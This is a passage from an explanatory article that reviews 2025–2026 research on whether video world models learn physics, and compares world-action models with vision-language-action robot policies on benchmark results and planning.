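All of these scores are far from 100. Surprisingly, CogVideoX-5B, a model from 2024, beats several models from 2026 when each starts from one image.

Small differences in this table mean little, because scores depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. Better prompts raised Sora 2's score from 15.7 to 26.5. With the original prompts, it had scored 40.6 six months earlier, in a single run in October 2025, soon after its release. OpenAI may have changed the model behind the service since then. Whatever the reason for the drop, a score for a model that runs on a company's servers is valid only for the date of the test.

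### Measuring the law itself

An alternative is to measure the objects in a video and check whether the numbers fit the law. This is harder than it sounds, because a video does not reveal its own scale. A cup that seems to fall too slowly could be a large cup far away, or the clip could be in slow motion. Ratios avoid the problem. If one ball drops from a height h₁ and another from h₂, the times they take obey

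t₁ / t₂ = √(h₁ / h₂)

so a ball dropped from four times the height takes twice as long. Gravity, the playing speed and the size of a pixel all cancel. *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear* (2025) makes this distinction between the law and its constants, and reports that video generators break the law as well. They also violate Galileo's principle that heavy and light objects fall together.

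Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, extended this kind of measurement to 40 tasks, from pendulums to magnets. Each of eight models received the same starting image and instructions and made four videos per task. Programs tracked the objects and compared the measurements with the law. Another model checked that the objects stayed consistent and the event was visible. This check supplies up to 15 of the 100 points, and a video that fails it gets no credit for physics. The three best models in October 2026 scored as follows:

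| Task | Seedance 2.5 | MiniMax H3 | Cosmos3-Super |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water levels in connected vessels | 97.0 | 98.2 | 97.7 |
| Reflection of a light beam | 96.2 | 49.8 | 0.0 |
| Free fall | 29.5 | 25.8 | 34.5 |
| Collision of equal masses | 25.4 | 26.1 | 14.5 |
| Water level as floating ice melts | 95.6 | 0.0 | 15.0 |
| The same, with a stone in the ice | 15.0 | 0.0 | 3.8 |
| Average of all 40 tasks | 57.8 | 54.9 | 42.5 |

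Free fall is probably the most familiar event in the set, and every free-fall video passed the consistency check. The eight models still averaged only 26.6, so the physics part of their score was between about 14 and 17 out of 100. A falling object covers a quarter of the distance in the first half of the time. A generated video may look acceptable even if the ball moves smoothly downwards at constant speed and so covers half the distance in that time.

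The two ice tasks are a good test of whether a model can apply the same rule to a different case. Floating ice displaces its own weight of water, so the water level stays the same when it melts. If a 25-gram stone with a volume of 10 cubic centimetres is frozen into 300 grams of ice, the floating block displaces 325 cubic centimetres of water. After the ice melts, the meltwater and the sunken stone take up only 310, so the level falls. Seedance scored 95.6 on the plain ice, but no model got any credit for physics on the ice with the stone. A generator could get the plain version right by leaving the water level unchanged, without using any principle of buoyancy. The scores do not show whether Seedance did this, because the stone also makes the scene harder to draw and measure.

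Gao and colleagues checked their measuring programs on 480 animations that obeyed the laws exactly, and the animations scored 97.5. This suggests the programs work well on clean animations, but in a realistic scene they may lose track of a ball more often and mark correct physics as wrong. When people ranked pairs of videos, their rankings agreed with the benchmark's 52 percent of the time and with another person's 57 percent of the time. People are evidently not very good at seeing these errors, which is a reason to measure them but also makes the measurements hard to check.

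The scores also include partial credit, so they are not the percentage of videos that are correct. In one pendulum task, for example, a relative error of 20 percent earns half the marks for that measurement, and an error of 5 percent earns 80 percent of them. A model that averages 58 may therefore be getting many things roughly right.

Other tests from 2026 also found interactions to be the weak point. *Principia* (2026) compares pairs of objects, such as blocks on springs, and shows generated videos in which both blocks travel about the same distance despite their different masses. In other videos, a third ball appears or rolling cylinders turn into different objects. *Apple-π* (2026) found that models generally do worse when one physical law takes over from another. If the cup slides off the table at 1 metre a second, it should land about 40 centimetres away. A model can show a realistic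 slide and a realistic fall but lose the cup's horizontal speed between them, so the cup lands at the foot of the table. Models also did worse on real scenes than on simulated ones governed by the same laws, which fits with CRONOS's finding that irrelevant changes to a scene affect predictions.

### Telling possible from impossible

All of these tests score the videos a model generates, so they cannot assess a JEPA, which generates none. Garrido and colleagues (2025) tested Meta's V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, with a method psychologists use on babies, who tend to look longer at impossible events. The model receives two nearly identical clips, one possible and one impossible. In the impossible clip, for example, an object rolls behind a screen and is missing when the screen comes down. The researchers measure the difference between the latents V-JEPA predicts and those it computes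 from the actual frames. V-JEPA passes if this error is larger for the impossible clip.

V-JEPA scored about 98 percent on IntPhys, a set of such clips on which guessing would score 50 percent. A model that predicted pixels did little better than chance. V-JEPA was trained only to fill in missing parts of ordinary videos, so its score is some of the best evidence that a network can learn from video that objects persist. The difference between the two models also supports LeCun's case for predicting latents rather than pixels.

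To pass this test, however, V-JEPA only has to make a larger error on one clip than on the other. Objects that vanish are rare in any video, so a model could pass by recognizing unusual events without having learned any quantitative physics, such as how to predict when a cup will land or how hard a push must be.

Meta then released IntPhys 2, a harder set with more complex scenes. Meta's *Leaderboard* for physical reasoning describes the task as separating possible from impossible events in varied virtual environments. Most models tested in 2025 scored close to 50 percent, while people were nearly perfect. The 98 percent on IntPhys therefore overstated how robust the ability was. Since IntPhys 2 is also computer-generated, some of the drop could come from unfamiliar-looking scenes, but a model that a robot relies on would have to handle those too, for example in a kitchen it hasn't seen before.

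### What the networks encode

A network might represent speed or direction correctly and still draw a bad video, so researchers look inside it, often with a *probe*, a simple formula trained to read a physical quantity from the network's internal numbers. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph et al., 2026) combined probes with other methods, including removing parts of the network's internal activity. According to the summary in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (Liu and Chen, 2026), the study found that a video model can represent the direction of motion through a pattern spread over many numbers rather than a single number.

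So failing to find a neat variable for direction does not prove that the network lacks the information. Even when probing succeeds, the network may contain information that it never uses in its predictions. For example, the colour of the cup is easy to read from most latents, though it should have no effect on how the cup falls.

Researchers can test whether a network uses a quantity by changing how the network represents it and checking how the predictions change. Liu and Chen did this with a small world model of two circles moving and colliding in a box. The model represented each situation with 192 internal numbers. Liu and Chen found a way to shift these numbers, along only four directions, to represent a different velocity for one circle. They made the change once and let the model predict the next 12 steps on its own. The predicted paths matched a simulator's paths for the new velocity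 closely enough to pass criteria fixed in advance. The model's predictions therefore depended on something that works like velocity.

The same method failed for position, because the edits did not pass the tests for changing only their target. The model was also much simpler than a video generator. It received the circles' positions and velocities as noisy numbers, and its training included pairs of simulated futures that differed only in a velocity. The experiment shows that a learned model can contain a usable physical variable, but it does not show that training on internet video produces one.

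### Scale, data and reasoning

Optimists reply that these results show only one moment in a fast-moving field. They include Motamed and colleagues, who expected training on more video, and more varied video, to improve physical understanding. On their original benchmark they were right. The best score from a video clip was 29.5 in January 2025, and Nvidia reported 59.7 for Cosmos3-Super in *Cosmos 3* in June 2026. From a single image, the best score rose from 22.8 to 43.8. But the size of the improvement depends a lot on the test. It looks smaller on the corrected benchmark, as CogVideoX-5B's score of 29.3 shows. On the exam by Gao and colleagues, however, the newer CogVideoX1.5-5B scored 18.8, against 57.8 for Seedance 2.5.

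Newer models do not always score higher. LTX-2.5 beats an earlier LTX-Video model when continuing a clip (44.7 to 39.9) but loses to it when starting from one image (25.4 to 27.0).

A small amount of better data can have a large effect. *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear* reports that a small add-on to a video generator, trained on only 100 examples, corrected errors in how objects fall and also worked on kinds of scene not among the examples. The paper concludes that the generator already contained the relevant knowledge and the add-on made it usable. This is a reasonable reading, since 100 clips are very few to learn gravity from, and it counts against the view that video models only copy the most similar training example. But falling is a simple motion with one main constant. A hundred clips would be less likely to fix collisions, which depend on mass, friction and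 the exact point of contact.

*PhysRVG* (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward physically correct motion. It trained on simple pendulums and collisions, and its example videos show the behaviour carrying over to new scenes, including some with several objects and successive collisions. The examples were selected, so they do not show how often this happens.

Another way to raise scores is to generate many videos and keep the best. Nvidia raised Cosmos3-Super from 43.8 to 48.9 this way, and from 59.7 to 63.4 when the model started from a clip. The selection method prefers videos that V-JEPA 2 can predict easily, as *GEOPHYS* (2026) explains. This result is useful for world models because V-JEPA 2, like Cosmos, learned from video, and its predictions apparently track real physics to some extent. It also shows that Cosmos can produce better videos than it usually does. A robot that has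 to choose an action quickly would have little time to generate every future many times.

Reasoning models can help in a different way. Liu and colleagues compared 100 videos from each of two generators with the real outcomes, and found that most failures were events that the generated videos left out or showed differently. In one video, a ball that should have rolled down a sheet of glass went back onto the table. Their system, STEP, uses GPT-6 Astra to plan the next event, sketches the movement, generates a short clip, checks whether the event occurred, and tries again if it didn't.

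With STEP, MiniMax H3's score rose from 36.4 to 38.4 when starting from an image and from 42.9 to 47.4 when starting from a clip. An older generator, a version of Wan 2.2, improved more when starting from an image, from 23.8 to 32.4. Similarly, in *Apple-π*, models that combine generation with stronger understanding scored higher on real scenes but still did worse on them than on simulated ones.

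These gains are evidence for combined systems, but not evidence that the generator learned physics from video, because STEP leaves its weights unchanged. A language model supplies the knowledge of what should happen next, and where STEP has an estimate of gravity, an explicit rule bends the path of a falling object. Larger models are not always better judges of physics. In *Principia*'s tests, larger versions of Gemini and Qwen did slightly worse than smaller ones.

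In *From Generation to Simulation*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) mainly object that world models sample from learned patterns rather than solve for how a physical system evolves, so nothing guarantees that they will obey physical laws. Their survey coded 200 papers published up to June 2026 against eight capabilities of conventional simulators. Only 17 percent of the papers made a main contribution to the physics engine, though this figure measures what researchers work on rather than how well the models perform.

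A video model that gave the right probabilities for every situation would respect physics as well as a physics solver does, and a conventional simulator with the wrong friction will also get the motion of a cup wrong. But the solver has a rule that still applies when the cup is twice as heavy as any before it. So far, the evidence that video models have such rules is limited to simple cases such as falling.

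Wang and colleagues also identify a shortcoming that better physics alone would not fix. A program connected to a conventional simulator can look up a cup's position, speed and weight. Only 6 of the 163 world models and related systems in the survey could provide such information while running. With most of the others, a robot's planner would have to work out from the generated pictures whether the cup was still standing.

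## Do robots that predict the future handle new tasks better?

A video model that predicts physics poorly can still be useful to a robot, because the robot needs to predict only a second or two ahead, and its camera then shows what really happened. A bigger difficulty is that people will ask a household robot to do things nobody demonstrated during its training. Some developers hope that a policy that predicts the scene will handle these requests better than one that only imitates recorded actions.

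### Two starting points

Most general robot policies start from a model already trained for another task. Nvidia's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* describes two competing approaches to choosing that model. A vision-language-action model (VLA) starts from a model trained on images and text. A world-action model (WAM) starts from a video model and learns to predict both the coming scene and the robot's actions. Both usually output a *chunk*, a short series of actions such as the next 1.6 seconds of movement.

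A robot model has to learn from robot recordings whatever it didn't learn in pre-training. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge et al., 2026) gives the example of a VLA that could move a Coke can to a picture of Taylor Swift. It could recognize the singer from its pre-training and had learned to move objects from robot data. But a VLA can't untie a shoelace if nobody recorded a robot doing so, because captioned images show what a shoelace is but not how to loosen one.

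A video model has probably seen people untie shoelaces. To use that knowledge, a WAM splits the problem in two:

p(o', a | h, g) = p(o' | h, g) × p(a | h, o')

Here o' is the next stretch of video, a is the chunk of actions taken during it, h is the history and g is the instruction. The first factor predicts what the scene will look like if the task goes well. The second is an inverse dynamics model, which infers the actions that would produce that video.

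Suppose a robot has learned to move cups around a table, and someone asks it to put one on a shelf. A VLA's training data has no recordings that connect this instruction to a movement. In a WAM, the video model may be able to predict what putting a cup on a shelf looks like, and the inverse dynamics model may have learned from the table tasks which commands raise the hand by 10 centimetres. Together they can produce a movement that no recording contains.

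This is the second line of Zhu's derivation with the instruction removed from the inverse dynamics model. Removing it assumes the video shows everything the instruction implies about the movement. That is reasonable for a path through the air, but less so for a grip, since a gentle squeeze and a firm one can look the same.

UniPi used this idea before the current models did. In 2023, it generated a video of the task and used a separate model to infer the actions. *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) explains that with this separation, the video model can learn from ordinary video and the action model from robot recordings. But any mistake in the video carries over into the actions.

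### DreamZero

In February 2026, Ye and colleagues at Nvidia presented DreamZero, a single network that does both jobs. It has 14 billion parameters and started as a version of Wan2.1, the generator that also supplied PAN's decoder. They trained it on about 500 hours of recordings of people remotely controlling an AgiBot G1, a wheeled robot with two arms, in 22 homes, shops, restaurants and other places. The operators did many different tasks instead of repeating a few.

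Nvidia ran the comparison itself, against its own VLA, GR00T N1.6, and Physical Intelligence's π0.5. Both had already trained on thousands of hours of data from other robots, and Ye and colleagues then trained them on the same recordings as DreamZero. The tests took place somewhere else, with unfamiliar objects. Each policy made 80 attempts at ten tasks that appeared in the recordings and 80 at ten that did not, such as ironing and untying shoelaces. The scores measure progress, so a robot that picks up the right object and then drops it still earns something:

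| Test | DreamZero | Best VLA |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks in new places | 62.2% | 27.4% |
| New tasks in new places | 39.5% | 16.3% |

DreamZero made more than twice as much progress in both tests. Without their earlier robot training, the VLAs scored close to zero.

However, a robot can make progress on a task without completing it. In another test, DreamZero controlled a Franka arm on 20 actions absent from its training data. It averaged 49 percent progress but completed only 9 of 40 attempts, while GR00T completed 5 and π0.5 completed 3. The VLAs often earned partial credit by reaching for an object and trying to grasp it, whatever the instruction was. DreamZero usually did what its predicted video showed, and most of its failures began with a mistake in the video.

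A better video model may make a better robot. After the same shortened training, the 14-billion-parameter version of DreamZero made 50 percent progress on easy tasks, while a 5-billion-parameter version made 21 percent. Enlarging a vision-language-action model to similar sizes didn't help. The robots running these models hovered near the objects without touching them and scored zero, though the models had no earlier robot training.

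Generating video is slow. A plain version of DreamZero needed 5.7 seconds on one graphics card to choose 1.6 seconds of movement. Ye and colleagues made it 38 times faster by splitting the work between two chips, skipping calculations whose results barely changed, using less precise arithmetic and training it to need fewer denoising steps. It can now update its actions about 7 times a second on two of Nvidia's GB200 chips. VLAs can update theirs more than 20 times a second on consumer hardware.

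After each chunk, DreamZero replaces its predicted frames with what its cameras recorded, which keeps errors from building up.

DreamZero can also learn from video without action labels. Ye and colleagues recorded a different robot doing nine new tasks eight times each (20 minutes in total), and people wearing cameras doing the same (12 minutes). They used the recordings only to improve the model's video predictions. Progress on the nine tasks rose from 38.3 percent to 55.4 percent with the robot videos and to 54.3 percent with the human videos.

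That result is impressive for so little video, but uncertain. The standard errors range from 7.6 to 10.4 points, so each gain is only about 1.2 to 1.4 times the standard error of the difference and could be luck. The videos also showed the tasks used in the test, so the robot had watched them even though it had never practised them.

### Does prediction matter only in training?

Video prediction could help a WAM in two ways. Learning to predict may teach the network about how objects move, or the robot may need to see a predicted future before it can choose an action. *Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong et al., 2026) tried to separate these two effects.

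A policy that imagines before acting in effect calculates

π(a | h, g) = Σ p(o' | h, g) × p(a | h, o', g)

where the sum runs over possible futures o'. In practice, the robot generates one future and acts on it. Fast-WAM outputs the actions on the left directly. Its video part, a 5-billion-parameter model, still learns to predict future frames during training, but the part that chooses actions can read only the features of the current frame. Because the actions never depend on the future frames, the robot can leave those frames out when it acts.

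On RoboTwin, a simulated test with 50 tasks for two-armed robots, Fast-WAM succeeded 91.8 percent of the time. Two versions that generated video of the future scored 90.6 and 91.3 percent, but a version that had never learned to predict video scored 83.8 percent. Fast-WAM took 190 milliseconds per chunk of actions, less than a quarter of the time taken by existing policies that imagine the future. Yuan and colleagues suggested that video prediction may be valuable mainly for what the network learns from it in training.

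The evidence supports this for familiar tasks. But RoboTwin tested the policies on tasks they had trained on, and the main attraction of WAMs is their ability to handle new ones. *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, September 2026) repeated the comparison under harder conditions. Its two policies had the same 5-billion-parameter video model, training data and training budget, and differed only in whether the action part could read the features of future frames.

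They used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four groups of tasks. On familiar tasks, the policy that generated the future succeeded 97.8 percent of the time and the one that dropped it 96.9 percent, much as Yuan and colleagues had found. The other tests separated them:

| Test | Generates the future | Drops the future |
|---|---|---|
| Changed cameras, lighting, layout and so on | 67.7% | 53.8% |
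| Only 10 demonstrations per task | 97.0% | 88.5% |
| New tasks, no data | 6.3% | 2.1% |
| New tasks, video without actions | 69.9% | 5.9% |

For the last two rows, Zhou and colleagues withheld one group of tasks at a time and trained the policies on the other three. In the final row, the video part also learned from recordings of the withheld tasks, with the actions removed.

The split into video prediction and inverse dynamics probably explains the large gap in that row. Both networks learned from the new videos what the tasks should look like. The action part of the policy that generates the future had already learned to turn a predicted change into movements, so it could do the same with the new predictions. The other policy's action part had learned to choose movements from the current frame alone, and none of its training linked the new tasks to any movement.

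The row above it shows that without any video of the new tasks, even the policy that generated the future almost always failed. In this test, predicting the future helped a robot mainly with tasks it had seen on video but never practised. The conditions were also favourable, since the videos presumably showed the same simulated arm that the policy controlled.

Kapoor, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *iWAM*, found a similar gap on DROID, the collection of robot recordings that V-JEPA 2-AC learned from. They compared Fast-WAM with a policy that generated a future frame and then inferred the actions. In unfamiliar simulated scenes, Fast-WAM succeeded 9.2 percent of the time and the other policy 96.7 percent. On a real robot, the figures were 13.3 and 80.0 percent, from 20 attempts at each of three tasks. In 80 percent of its attempts to put three blocks in a bowl, Fast-WAM placed at least one,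 but it never placed all three. It also sometimes handled objects unrelated to the instruction.

The gap is smaller in some tests. On a set of altered LIBERO tasks, the policy that generated the future led by 7 points when Kapoor and colleagues trained the video and action parts together, and by 3 points when they trained them one after the other. So Fast-WAM does have a weakness, but how large it is depends on the training method and on how different the test is from the training data.

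### One pass over pure noise

Zhou and colleagues next tested how clear the predicted future had to be. Their policy normally generated this prediction in ten denoising steps, and the action part read the network's internal features at every step. In the test, they stopped the video part after fewer steps and let the action part continue with the last features it had received.

The policy performed almost as well after one step as after all ten, even though the places for the future frames contain only random noise in that step. On one group of LIBERO tasks, the one-step policy beat the policy that drops the future by 8 to 90 points, depending on the test, and running the other nine steps raised none of the scores by more than 2 points.

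The noise obviously contains no information about the future. The reason it works lies in what flow matching trains the network to do with it. In the notation used earlier, z is the clean future, ε is the noise, c is the context, and the network has to output the velocity z − ε. When several futures are possible, it minimizes its error by outputting their average. At the start of generation, its input is pure noise, which is the same whatever the future will be, so the best output is

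v(ε, 0, c) = E[ z | c ] − ε

The network can copy ε from its input, but it has to calculate the rest, the average future, from the current image and the instruction. Suppose that in recordings with the instruction "move the cup to the middle", the cup ends up there 90 percent of the time and tips over 10 percent of the time. If the latent is +1 for the first outcome and −1 for the second, the average is 0.8. A well-trained network has to work this out in its first pass, before the frames show anything.

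The later steps turn this rough expectation into a sharp picture of one future. The robot apparently doesn't need such details as the reflections on the cup or the exact folds of a sleeve. The action part takes the network's internal features as input rather than its output, so it may get more information than the average.

Another experiment showed that the choice of extra input matters. When Zhou and colleagues trained a version with zeros in place of the noise, its success on new tasks learned from video fell from 97.2 to 9.8 percent. With numbers that the network could adjust during training, success was only 10.6 percent. Throughout pre-training, the video model had turned noise into predictions. It had never received zeros as input, so they did not trigger predictions.

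DreamZero had already provided some evidence for this. When Ye and colleagues cut its generation from four steps to one, its progress at clearing a table fell from 83 to 52 percent. They then trained it to choose actions while the video was still mostly noise, and progress with a single step rose to 74 percent.

Simple-WAM, the policy that Zhou and colleagues built from this finding, makes one pass over noise and then chooses its actions. Half of its training examples start from pure noise, which trains it for that pass. It takes 75 milliseconds per chunk, compared with 287 for the policy that generates the future and 62 for the one that drops it. On new LIBERO tasks learned from video, it succeeded 73.6 percent of the time. Under changed conditions it succeeded 79.5 percent of the time, compared with 67.7 percent for the policy that generates the future. Zhou and colleagues suggest that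 strange lighting or unfamiliar camera angles degrade a generated video, and that Simple-WAM avoids this problem because it uses noise instead.

Simple-WAM was also tested on a real two-armed robot. Its score on a new task, storing objects in a given order, rose from 2.2 to 87.8 percent after it was given videos of the task. The policy that generates the future reached 68.9 percent, and the policy that drops that step reached 10.0 percent.

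Both sides were partly right. Yuan and colleagues were right that a robot doesn't need to generate video, but wrong that it doesn't need to predict while it acts, at least for new tasks. The useful part seems to be a rough internal prediction of how the scene will change, which the network forms before it generates any images. "Imagination" is a misleading word for this because it suggests a picture.

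A rough expectation may be too vague when a task has several good solutions. If half the operators pushed the cup from the left and half from the right, the average future shows neither push. The action part can still choose a side, since it too generates actions by flow matching, but it could not get that choice from the video features. Kapoor and colleagues report that policies trained with unrelated random noise learn poorly from data as varied as DROID.

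Their remedy runs flow matching backwards. Each starting noise leads to one future, so a program can recover the noise that would have produced the recorded future. In the earlier cup example, positive noise led to the slide and negative noise to the tip. Training the action part with the recovered noise links each recorded action to the future recorded with it. Kapoor and colleagues also trained the video part to go from noise to future in one pass, so that its features reflect the future it reaches. When the robot acts, it samples new noise, which commits it to one possible future without generating that future. In simulation, this method succeeded almost as often as the policy that generates a frame and was about six times faster.

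*Latent Action as Intention Enables Efficient Future Imagination for World Action Models* (2026) proposes a policy that predicts a short sequence of latent actions, which are compact codes for the changes between frames, and uses them as a plan. The policy still explicitly predicts how the task should progress, but it doesn't generate video.

It is too early to say which shortcut is best. Zhou and colleagues used a 5-billion-parameter video model without broad robot pre-training, and they say their conclusions may not hold for larger models or models with that training. Their results also varied by benchmark. After learning from video, LingBot-VA, another WAM that generates the future, succeeded on 71.1 percent of attempts at new tasks in LIBERO but only 1.1 percent in RoboTwin.

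### More video, and tests by other teams

If a WAM gets its knowledge of new tasks from video, more video should help. *ZimaBlue* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with up to 120,000 hours of video, most of it filmed by people wearing cameras as they worked with their hands. That is more than seven times the waking hours of LeCun's four-year-old. The model then trained on 6,000 hours of recordings from several robots, and finally on DROID.

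They tested four versions on a Franka arm, with ten attempts at each of 12 tasks that had no demonstrations in the training data. Eight took place under normal conditions. The other four added unfamiliar tablecloths, distracting objects or flashing lights. The table also includes the published DROID versions of DreamZero and π0.5:

| Policy | Normal | Altered | All 12 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZimaBlue, DROID only | 46.7% | 15.0% | 36.1% |
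| With 6,000 hours from several robots | 57.9% | 22.5% | 46.1% |
| With 60,000 hours of video as well | 82.9% | 35.0% | 66.9% |
| With 120,000 hours of video as well | 87.9% | 57.5% | 77.8% |
| DreamZero | 61.7% | 37.5% | 53.6% |
| π0.5 | 65.4% | 32.5% | 54.4% |

The second 60,000 hours of video added only 5 points under normal conditions but 22.5 under altered ones, where broad experience ought to matter most. The overall rise from 46.1 to 77.8 percent is too large to dismiss, but the exact benefit of the extra video is uncertain because each score for altered conditions comes from just 40 attempts, and the versions with more video presumably also trained for longer.

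Faster reactions also helped. ZimaBlue has a slow network that predicts how the scene will change and a small, fast one that chooses actions from those predictions and the latest camera image. The slow network alone succeeded 63.9 percent of the time, and adding the fast one raised that by nearly 14 points. After further compression, the system updated its actions every 33 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card and still scored 75.0 percent.

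The bottom rows are the best check on Nvidia's claims for DreamZero because they come from another team. Wu and colleagues found that DreamZero and π0.5 performed equally well, whereas Nvidia had found a large advantage for DreamZero. The two teams used different tasks, and Wu and colleagues gave partial credit on only one of their 12. DreamZero's only robot data was DROID, while π0.5 had trained on more than 10,000 hours of robot data, so the tie still suggests that pre-training on video can replace a lot of robot data. It does not show that WAMs are generally better than VLAs at new tasks.

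A third team got a result more like Nvidia's. In *XPACE*, XPENG Robotics' World Model Team (2026) trained a WAM for the company's IRON humanoid on 5,000 hours of human and robot video. In 60 attempts across three tasks, XPACE succeeded 68.3 percent of the time, compared with 40.0 percent for DreamZero and 6.7 percent for GR00T. All three policies learned from the same robot recordings and the same human recordings with action labels, but only XPACE had an extra round of training on video. The team therefore warns against reading the result as a comparison of designs.

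One of the three tasks, stacking bowls, appeared in the human recordings but not in the robot ones. XPACE completed it in 15 of 20 attempts. This is good evidence that a robot can learn a skill from recordings of people, though not that it can do so from video alone, because some of the recordings included hand and wrist positions. IRON also has hands with fingers, so the same kind of action label could describe both its movements and a person's. A robot with a simple gripper would have less in common with the people it learned from.

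The XPENG team also measured how the extra video affected the policy's errors in predicting recorded actions. An eighth of the video reduced those errors by 8.1 percent and all of it by 12.5 percent, so the first eighth gave most of the benefit. ZimaBlue's results under altered conditions don't level off in this way. The two measures are hard to compare, since a small improvement in each action can decide whether a long task succeeds.

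VLAs can also improve with more data, if a company can afford to collect it. On RoboCasa365, a simulated set of kitchen tasks, ZimaBlue averaged a 49.5 percent success rate, the best of any WAM in the comparison. Xiaomi-Robotics-1, a VLA trained on 100,000 hours of real robot data, averaged 57.4 percent. On new combinations of skills, it succeeded almost twice as often as ZimaBlue (32.1 percent against 16.5). Robots can evidently handle new tasks without predicting the future. The main advantage of prediction may be that it lets developers replace some expensive robot recordings with cheap video.

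### Combining the two

*Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* predicts that WAMs will become the second major recipe for robot policies, but that a hybrid of WAM and VLA will probably win eventually. The two do seem to have complementary strengths. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, π0.5 performed better than Simple-WAM when cameras, lighting and layouts changed (84.4 percent against 79.5), at least partly because of its robot pre-training. But π0.5 succeeded on only 9.4 percent of attempts at new tasks, and its usual training gave it no way to learn from videos without recorded actions.

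*Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that comparisons between VLAs and WAMs mix three separate choices: which pre-trained model to start from, whether to learn from future frames during training, and whether to process the future when acting. Their hybrid model predicts a latent representation of the future frame during training, much as a JEPA does, and skips this prediction when the robot acts. Because it never generates images, it can start from any kind of visual model.

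On altered LIBERO tasks, a model that started from an image generator succeeded 80.0 percent of the time when it was trained to predict a latent of a future frame. The same network scored 65.3 percent when it was trained to generate the future image, and 61.4 percent when it was trained only on actions. Predicting a latent of the current frame gave 69.7 percent, so about 10 points came from predicting the future frame rather than the current one. This supports LeCun's view that a model can learn more from predicting latents than from generating images.

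A version that started from Qwen3.5-2B, a small vision-language model, scored 81.1 percent. The 1-point difference from the version built on an image generator could be due to chance over 1,506 attempts. The two versions also differ in design, so the test can't show which kind of pre-training is better. But a policy can learn from future frames without starting from a video or image generator, so a VLA can have one of the main advantages of a WAM.

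However, changed lighting and moved objects are an easier test than a new task. Like Fast-WAM, Yu and colleagues' hybrid does not predict the future when it acts. In Zhou and colleagues' LIBERO tests, that design fell furthest behind on tasks it had been trained on only through video. A hybrid may therefore also need to do some prediction while the robot moves. The added delay need not be long, since Simple-WAM's single pass over noise took only 13 milliseconds more per chunk than skipping prediction.

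## Can robots plan, practise and be tested inside a learned world model?

A world-action model combines prediction and policy in one network. Developers can also keep the world model separate and use it in place of the real world. The robot's software sends it actions and receives predicted images or latents, as if the robot had really moved. This has three main uses:

| Use | Input | Repeated steps | Output | Typical failure |
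|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | A camera image and a goal | Propose actions, predict and score the results, carry out the first part of the best plan | The next movement | The plan works only in the model, or takes too long to find |
| Practice | Recorded situations, a policy and a way to score it | The policy acts, the model predicts, and training favours what scored well | A better policy | The policy learns to use the model's mistakes |
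| Testing | Starting images and a finished policy | The policy acts, the model predicts, and a judge marks the result | An estimated success rate | The video or the judge is wrong |

### Planning

V-JEPA 2 and H-JEPA plan by searching for actions whose predicted outcome is close to the goal in latent space. The simplest search tries actions at random, which becomes inefficient when there are many numbers to choose. Halving the gap between neighbouring candidates in every dimension takes 2^d times as many candidates, where d is the number of dimensions. That is 8 times as many for the position of a hand (d = 3), 128 times as many for an action of seven numbers, and about a billion trillion times as many for a sequence of ten such actions.

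A planner published in July 2026 avoids most of this search by starting from a sensible guess. Zhang, Huang and Du (2026), in *World Action Planner*, combined a video-generating world model with Gemini 3.0 Flash, a model that handles images and text. The system works in four steps:

1. Gemini looks at pictures from several cameras and marks where the gripper should go. A program calculates the position in three dimensions, and an ordinary controller turns it into motor commands.
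2. The world model generates a video of the movement. Gemini checks it for problems, such as a collision, and shifts the target if necessary.
3. For precise work, the planner tries several nearby targets, generates a video of each, and has Gemini choose the best.
4. The robot carries out the movement, and the process starts again at the next part of the task.

The researchers also tested the same planner without the world model, so that Gemini's first proposal went straight to the robot. These are the success rates, with the vision-language-action model π0.5 for comparison:

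| Test | Without world model | With world model | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two familiar tasks in a row (simulated) | 42.0% | 72.0% | 9.6% |
| Objects in new places (simulated) | 37.7% | 82.0% | 1.7% |
| New tasks (simulated) | 40.0% | 78.0% | 10.0% |
| New tasks (real arm) | 10.0% | 65.0% | 0.0% |

The real arm had to put a green or a purple can into a basket. Before the test, it tried ten times with the green can and failed every time, hitting the rim or dropping the can outside the basket. The world model had already trained on simulated tasks, and these ten failures were its only training data from the real robot. It then predicted collisions with the rim for the purple can as well, and Gemini raised the target to avoid them. The robot still failed in 14 of the 40 test attempts, six times because it had left too little room above the rim.

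The zero for π0.5 is not very informative, because that policy learns by copying successes and the ten recordings contained none. The planner also had ready-made routines for closing and opening the gripper. The fair comparison is between the two versions of the planner, which succeeded in 4 and 26 of 40 attempts. That is strong evidence that the predictions helped, but only for one kind of task.

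The main drawback is speed. The world model takes about 17 seconds on an A100 graphics card to generate one second of video. Checking and correcting a movement takes about 30 seconds, and the search among nearby targets takes 2 to 3 minutes. With the correction step, the real robot took about 2 minutes per can. That might be acceptable for clearing a table overnight, but it's far too slow to catch a tipping cup.

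Planning also has a theoretical advantage when a robot must learn many tasks, because the same forward model can be used for all of them. In a simplified setting, Zhang, Huang and Du prove that with K training episodes, a planner's shortfall from the best possible performance shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, however many tasks there are. For any imitator, there are cases where the average shortfall grows with the number of tasks divided by K. The proof assumes the planner has an accurate test of success, even for tasks it has never trained on. In the real system, Gemini provides that test and can be wrong.

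### Practice

A planner has to compute predictions every time the robot acts, which takes time. Training a policy in the model beforehand lets the robot act quickly. Sutton's Dyna trained this way between real moves, and Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller entirely inside a model of *Doom*. A more recent line of agents, called Dreamer, has applied the idea to Minecraft, where an experienced player needs about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions to find a diamond.

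Dreamer 3, presented in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), found diamonds without human examples, but it had to play the real game for up to 100 million steps. A robot that learned this way would break a lot of cups. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, therefore gave its successor, Dreamer 4, only 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing. It trained in three phases:

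1. The world model learned to predict the next frames from the earlier ones and the player's actions.
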